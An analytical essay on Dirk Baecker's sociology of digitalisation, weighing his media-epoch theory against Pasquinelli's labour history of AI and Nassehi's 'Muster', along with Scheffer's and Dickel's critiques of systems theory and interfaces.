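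Baecker thinks this could go in two directions. Societies could learn to keep accounts of social, cultural and ecological gains and losses, with money as one currency among several, and leave the judgement to individuals. Or bureaucracies could monopolise the bookkeeping, as with China's social credit systems, and fix in advance what counts as a debt. He considers it decisive who draws up the balance and what they conclude from it.

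Baecker raises but does not solve a problem with the hopeful direction, which is how accounts of non-economic matters could bind people as strongly as financial ones do. A merchant who ignores her books goes bankrupt, but a company with a terrible ecological balance can carry on for decades. Double-entry books also work because both sides are in the same currency and must balance. Steps, e-mails and tonnes of carbon dioxide have no common unit, and any unit invented for them would closely resemble money.

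### Did computing come from the division of labour?

In Baecker's scheme, a new medium comes first, and work changes as society learns to handle it. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli reverses this order in *The Eye of the Master*, a social history of artificial intelligence. Baecker (2025) called the book an outstanding contribution in *Im physikalischen Register* ("In the physical register"), his review of the German edition.

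Pasquinelli starts with Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines and in 1832 published a book on the economy of manufactures. Babbage noticed that the principles of his Difference Engine matched what he saw in workshops. With the "eye of the master", the manufacturer broke a complicated job into simple steps, which made production cheaper and could also prepare the job for machines. This division also preserved the hierarchy of a master who analysed the work, foremen who coordinated it and labourers who carried out the steps.

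In Pasquinelli's account, Alan Turing still pictured his intelligent machine this way. Mathematicians at the top would analyse the problems, others in the middle would design the algorithms, and assistants at the bottom, usually called "girls", would enter the data. Pasquinelli finds the same arrangement today between programmers in rich countries and the many low-paid workers in the Global South who prepare data for AI. Baecker concludes from this that computing had to raise productivity while leaving the hierarchy more or less in place, two demands that often conflict.

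Pasquinelli's account is a serious rival to the theory of media epochs. If he is right, the computer already had the factory's order built into it and so did not come to the factory from outside. His examples, from Babbage to today's data work, are also more concrete than much of what Baecker says about his four epochs. But they do not show that this order must last, and Baecker objects on this point. He asks whether a society whose hierarchy was the model for AI will stay tied to that hierarchy once AI succeeds, and whether an eye that recognises patterns must also subjugate and watch.

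His own answer in the review is again heterarchy. People and machines may change places, as long as somebody or something connects the variety at the bottom with orientation at the top. But he also writes that hierarchy still works when it stays latent, perhaps even more effectively. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 claim that digital networks replace hierarchy.

In the review, Baecker also considers the Durkheim test, which is whether a machine can fit into a social community, to have now been passed. He uses a more lenient version here, in which machines only have to make themselves useful in the work of a community and society, and by that standard it is hard to disagree.

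In 2017 Baecker had been more worried. He wrote that projects deserve to be called agile only while digital devices leave room for human initiative. Otherwise, he warned, people would sprint straight into machines that no longer give them orders, because the machines carry out the orders faster and better themselves. These machines would only test how people respond, "for whatever purpose".

Part of this has since happened in software development, where agile work began. AI agents now write and test much of the code that a team would once have planned as a sprint, but people still give most of the orders. A developer describes a task, splits it into steps and judges the results, much as Babbage's manufacturer did. So far this fits Pasquinelli's account rather well. It fits less well when one agent splits up the task, a second writes the code and a third reviews it, and the developer approves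 the result because the third found nothing wrong.

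## How has the book been received, and do the objections hold?

The sociologists Scheffer and Dickel both discuss Baecker's book alongside a rival, *Muster* ("Patterns") by Armin Nassehi, who teaches in Munich and also builds on Luhmann. Nassehi (2019) promised the first social theory of digital society, a year after Baecker's book came out. Scheffer reviewed the two books together for Goethe University's research magazine in 2020 and found that their diagnoses could hardly differ more.

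### Patterns or networks

Nassehi starts by asking which problem digitalisation solves. He thinks most writers skip this question, take digital technology as given and ask what it does to jobs, privacy or people's self-image. He counts much of the literature on the control surplus, including Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, among these studies of consequences.

His own answer is that modern society is too complex for anyone to see its order directly, although people behave with great regularity. Officials, librarians and bookkeepers were already making these regularities visible with statistics, files and catalogues, and computers do the same far more thoroughly. Scheffer describes this as intensification rather than a break, and adds that digitalisation makes people uneasy because they find out that what they took for their individuality is a pattern.

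Nassehi goes further and claims that modern society "was always already digital". As Dickel explains, he means that law, the economy and science each sort the world by their own either/or. A court decides whether something is lawful or unlawful. A shop only needs to know whether the customer has paid, and the customer doesn't need to know what the cashier thinks or feels. On this view, digital technology suited a society that already treated people mainly as carriers of information.

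The argument depends on a broad use of the word "digital". A judge may spend months on witnesses, tone of voice and conflicting expert reports before arriving at "unlawful", which has little in common with a chip switching between two voltages. Nassehi has shown that the two are alike in form. This makes the success of computers less surprising, but it doesn't prove that computers continue the same development.

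Scheffer reads Baecker as saying that the ties people make and drop by clicking, following, sharing and ignoring are thin and short-lived but have effects in large numbers, and that groups form around a single topic or attitude. Scheffer's example is Fridays for Future, the school climate strike movement, which he regards as partly a product of social media.

The 2026 book gives a reason why such networks should cut across law, politics and the economy. Baecker writes that all data are equal before the computer. Once political, economic, scientific and religious data are in the same format, anyone with a business model can combine them, ignoring the distinctions that modern institutions taught people to make. He expects this to undermine those institutions and favour ventures that spot opportunities others miss.

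Scheffer traces the disagreement partly to emphasis. Nassehi studies what a society learns about itself through data, while Baecker studies what people set in motion with digital devices. Nassehi also objects directly that talk of everything becoming a project perhaps follows society's descriptions of itself too closely (*Muster*, p. 43, quoted in Scheffer). This objection fits Baecker's essays on agile work rather well, since they rely mainly on what managers and organisation theorists write. A firm can call everything a project and still run on annual budgets and permanent contracts. But courts and ministries also describe themselves, usually as clearly separate from one another, and a sociologist should not accept those descriptions uncritically either.

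### What evidence would count

Scheffer concludes that the dispute is largely empirical. He asks for close studies of what people do in parliaments, courts, laboratories, companies, families and social movements, where analogue and digital activities can no longer be separated. He doesn't say which findings would favour which side, but one can infer some of this.

A supermarket chain wants its loyalty-card data for setting prices, an insurer for setting premiums, a political party for canvassing and the police for checking an alibi. Whether this supports Nassehi or Baecker depends on what happens when the four users' criteria clash, not on their shared interest in the data. If a judge throws out accurate data because the police obtained them unlawfully, the law is still following its own rule, as Nassehi would expect. It would support Baecker if most such cases never reached a judge because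 a platform had closed the suspect's account, an employer had ended the contract and acquaintances had broken off contact, each reacting to the others.

Fridays for Future is evidence for both sides. Pupils in many countries organised strikes within months, without a party or a union, which looks like Baecker's fleeting network. But they addressed their demands to governments. In 2021 a group of mostly young complainants, some of them from the movement, won a partial victory at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court with arguments about basic rights, so the binding decision came from an institution older than the network.

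Baecker's claim can't be tested by how long groups and institutions last, because durability doesn't decide between the two theories. In his conference paper, he argues that structures exist only while somebody calls on them, almost like events, and that fast repetition merely gives the impression of stability. He could therefore describe a court that has worked in the same way for fifty years as repetition, so it would not be a counterexample. A better test is whose criteria prevail in a conflict.

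In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker also considers how people present themselves, taking up the idea of "profilicity" from the philosophers Hans-Georg Moeller and Paul J. D'Ambrosio. In print society it was important to be somewhat opaque, because lovers, voters and customers whom nobody could fully predict kept people alert in love, politics and the economy. People on social media instead build a profile that makes them easy to find and compare, and Baecker is struck by how well their wish to be identifiable matches other people's interest in identifying them. If this is right, the unease that Nassehi explains should be weaker among people who grew up with profiles. Nassehi could reply with his point that middle-class life in the West involved self-tracking and self-discipline long before computers.

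Scheffer also mentions a case that fits neither book well. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed currency traders whose screens show them a market that exists nowhere else. For these traders, what happens on the screen is the event, and the interface is where they act. They are not looking for patterns behind the events or making friends.

### How does anything become digital?

Dickel also finds interfaces missing from systems theory. He criticizes the theory as a whole, in the versions of Nassehi, Esposito, Baecker and others, and cites the 2018 book as only one of several texts.

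Dickel begins with the claim, shared by these writers, that systems theory suits digital society especially well because it has long dealt with codes, programs and operations that nobody can see into. It also describes both people and computers as units that process information.

Dickel then turns to critics who see this close fit as a problem. The sociologist Scott Lash thinks Luhmann described the information society of his own time and mistook it for society in general. The media theorist Erich Hörl sees the computer as the theory's blind spot, because it shaped Luhmann's concepts without his noticing. Dickel grants that knowing when and where a theory arose doesn't make it false, but he thinks the critics have a point.

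The literary scholar Niels Werber made the sharpest point in 2004. Luhmann wrote that structural couplings digitalise analogue conditions. Language does this, for example, when it turns a continuous stream of experience into statements that somebody can accept or reject. In that sense, people in oral cultures were already digitalising their surroundings. Werber concludes that if every communication system has always worked this way, breaks between media are irrelevant to the theory. This is a difficulty for Baecker's book, because the "4.0" in its title refers to four such breaks.

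Dickel draws a narrower conclusion: systems theory describes social life well once it is digital, but does not explain how the analogue becomes digital. For example, when a customer weighs a bag of apples at a self-service till and taps a picture, the till registers a variety and a weight. The price, the receipt and the next order to the wholesaler follow from these. A systems theorist can describe everything from the registration on, but this account leaves out how a bag of damp, bruised fruit became "Braeburn, 1.2 kg", who chose the pictures, and what customers do with a fruit that has none.

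He therefore proposes that sociologists study interfaces, which he describes as hinges that translate the analogue into the digital and back. They can connect people with machines or machines with each other. An interface draws a boundary and determines what counts as a participant on either side and how the participants can make contact. It also hides much of each side from the other. The customer needn't know how the till works, and the till needs no information about the customer beyond the tap. Dickel thinks that a society full of interfaces learns to forget its analogue surroundings.

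Dickel applies this to machines that take part in communication. He argues that chatbots work only in a society whose members already chat, because these people are used to meeting each other as text or as voices without bodies. On a screen, it makes no technical difference whether a person or a program is behind the text. Baecker's 2017 definition refers to what others perceive in the machine and ascribe to it. Dickel adds that they learned to do so through years of practice with messages from other people.

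### Interfaces in Baecker's own work

Baecker says more about interfaces than this criticism suggests. In his conference paper, whose latest references date from 2020, he states that every digitalisation amounts to introducing an interface. Using terms from the computer scientist Frieder Nake, he says that a digital object such as an app has a "subface", where the machine computes, and a "surface", which people see, touch and interpret. The subface runs in a loop and waits for somebody to use it.

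At the till, the subface is the program with its codes and prices, and the surface is the screen with the pictures. Baecker insists that the surface works only if it attracts a body, fascinates a brain, convinces a consciousness and fits a social situation. He suspects that designers usually play one of these off against another. For instance, a customer may tap the first plausible picture of an apple because impatient shoppers are waiting behind them.

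The paper also warns against simply equating systems with the digital and their surroundings with the analogue, which is close to Dickel's own concern. The 2026 book opens on the analogue side. In it, Baecker calls digitalisation "an analogue phenomenon" and points out that somebody has to recognise, prepare and measure a state of affairs before any device can compute it. He admits that the interface between analogue and digital is far from clear in theory, and reports that computer scientists say they try out what works.

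The charge that systems theorists ignore interfaces does not hold for Baecker's later work. The historical part of the criticism is stronger. In both texts Baecker keeps Luhmann's wide concept, in which organisms, minds and societies all digitalise their surroundings, and in 2026 he presents his book as an attempt to clarify it. Dickel wants to treat this generalisation as a product of the computer age. Baecker also describes the interface in general terms, whereas Dickel asks for an account of how particular translations came about and what they pushed aside.

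Dickel draws on Luhmann to find a way out of Werber's difficulty. Luhmann conceded that each new medium drew the boundary between communication and everything else more sharply. With writing and print, only those who could in principle be authors still counted as social actors without question. Baecker could therefore say that people have always translated the analogue, but differently in each epoch. He would then have to show what the translation included and excluded for each of his four media.

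### Does the medium cause the structure?

Baecker's epochs have also reached people who don't read sociological theory. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education and the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin included Baecker in their lecture series "Making Sense of the Digital Society" and published a video of almost two hours in April 2019. An Austrian school website offers the diagram *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft*. Baecker's April 2023 publication list includes no translation of the 2018 book, but readers who don't know German can read his English essay on who qualifies for communication.

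The Austrian diagram also shows how easily the scheme can be read as a causal chain. It links media, surplus meaning and social forms with verbs such as "produce", "requires" and "is reduced by". A pupil could reasonably conclude that a new medium causes a new social order. Sociologists call this view media determinism, and Dickel's summary of Baecker, that the change from print to computers amounts to the end of modern society, comes close to it.

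Nassehi's method implies the opposite view, though he does not develop it as an attack on Baecker. He refuses to treat digitalisation as an independent cause whose effects on society one then measures. He argues that a technology succeeds only if a society can already do something with it. Radio needed centralised states, things worth saying to everyone and a population that broadcasters could imagine as one audience. He allows that a technology can create its own demand, as the railway did in North America, but says it still needs favourable conditions. Pasquinelli's history, in which computing grew out of the division of labour, also supports this view.

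Baecker's answer has to come from his general theory, in which structural couplings irritate a system without determining what it does. A contract, for example, couples the economy to the law. A late delivery can concern both a firm and a court, but the firm treats it as a cost and the court as a question of liability. Similarly, a medium could expose a society to more communication than it can handle without determining how the society responds. His 2007 account fits this, since it allows that institutions may fail to adapt and that a medium may then remain marginal.

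This rules out the crude version of the charge. A milder version still applies, because the table lists only one structural form for each medium. If societies are free to respond in their own way, the same medium should lead to several forms, and the history of printing suggests that it did. Printers in China used woodblocks and printers in Korea cast metal type well before Gutenberg, yet neither country developed the separate spheres of politics, law, science and economy that Luhmann describes for early modern Europe. Baecker could reply that the habit of comparing texts was less widespread there. But then the surplus of critique depends on who prints, for whom and under whose supervision, as well as on the medium.

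For computers, this would mean that the control surplus and its structural form, the network, also depend on who keeps the registers. Baecker partly accepts this in his essay on digital capital, where much depends on who draws up the balance sheet. He would be more consistent if he treated the network as one possible answer to computers, with other answers elsewhere.

Nassehi's alternative also has a weakness, because it risks being circular. If every successful technology must have met a receptive society, a technology's success is also the main evidence that the society was receptive. He tries to avoid this by leaving both the problem and the solution open at the start, but that makes it harder to say what would prove him wrong.

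Nassehi's own recollections also give Baecker some support. As a student around 1980, he typed his papers on an East German typewriter, and every correction left a visible mark on the page. On his first computer, corrections left no marks, and a half-finished text already looked finished. He writes that the computer was more than a better typewriter, because it changed what kind of thing a text was. He had bought it as a tool for his work, but that purpose didn't help him decide what to make of drafts that looked like final versions.
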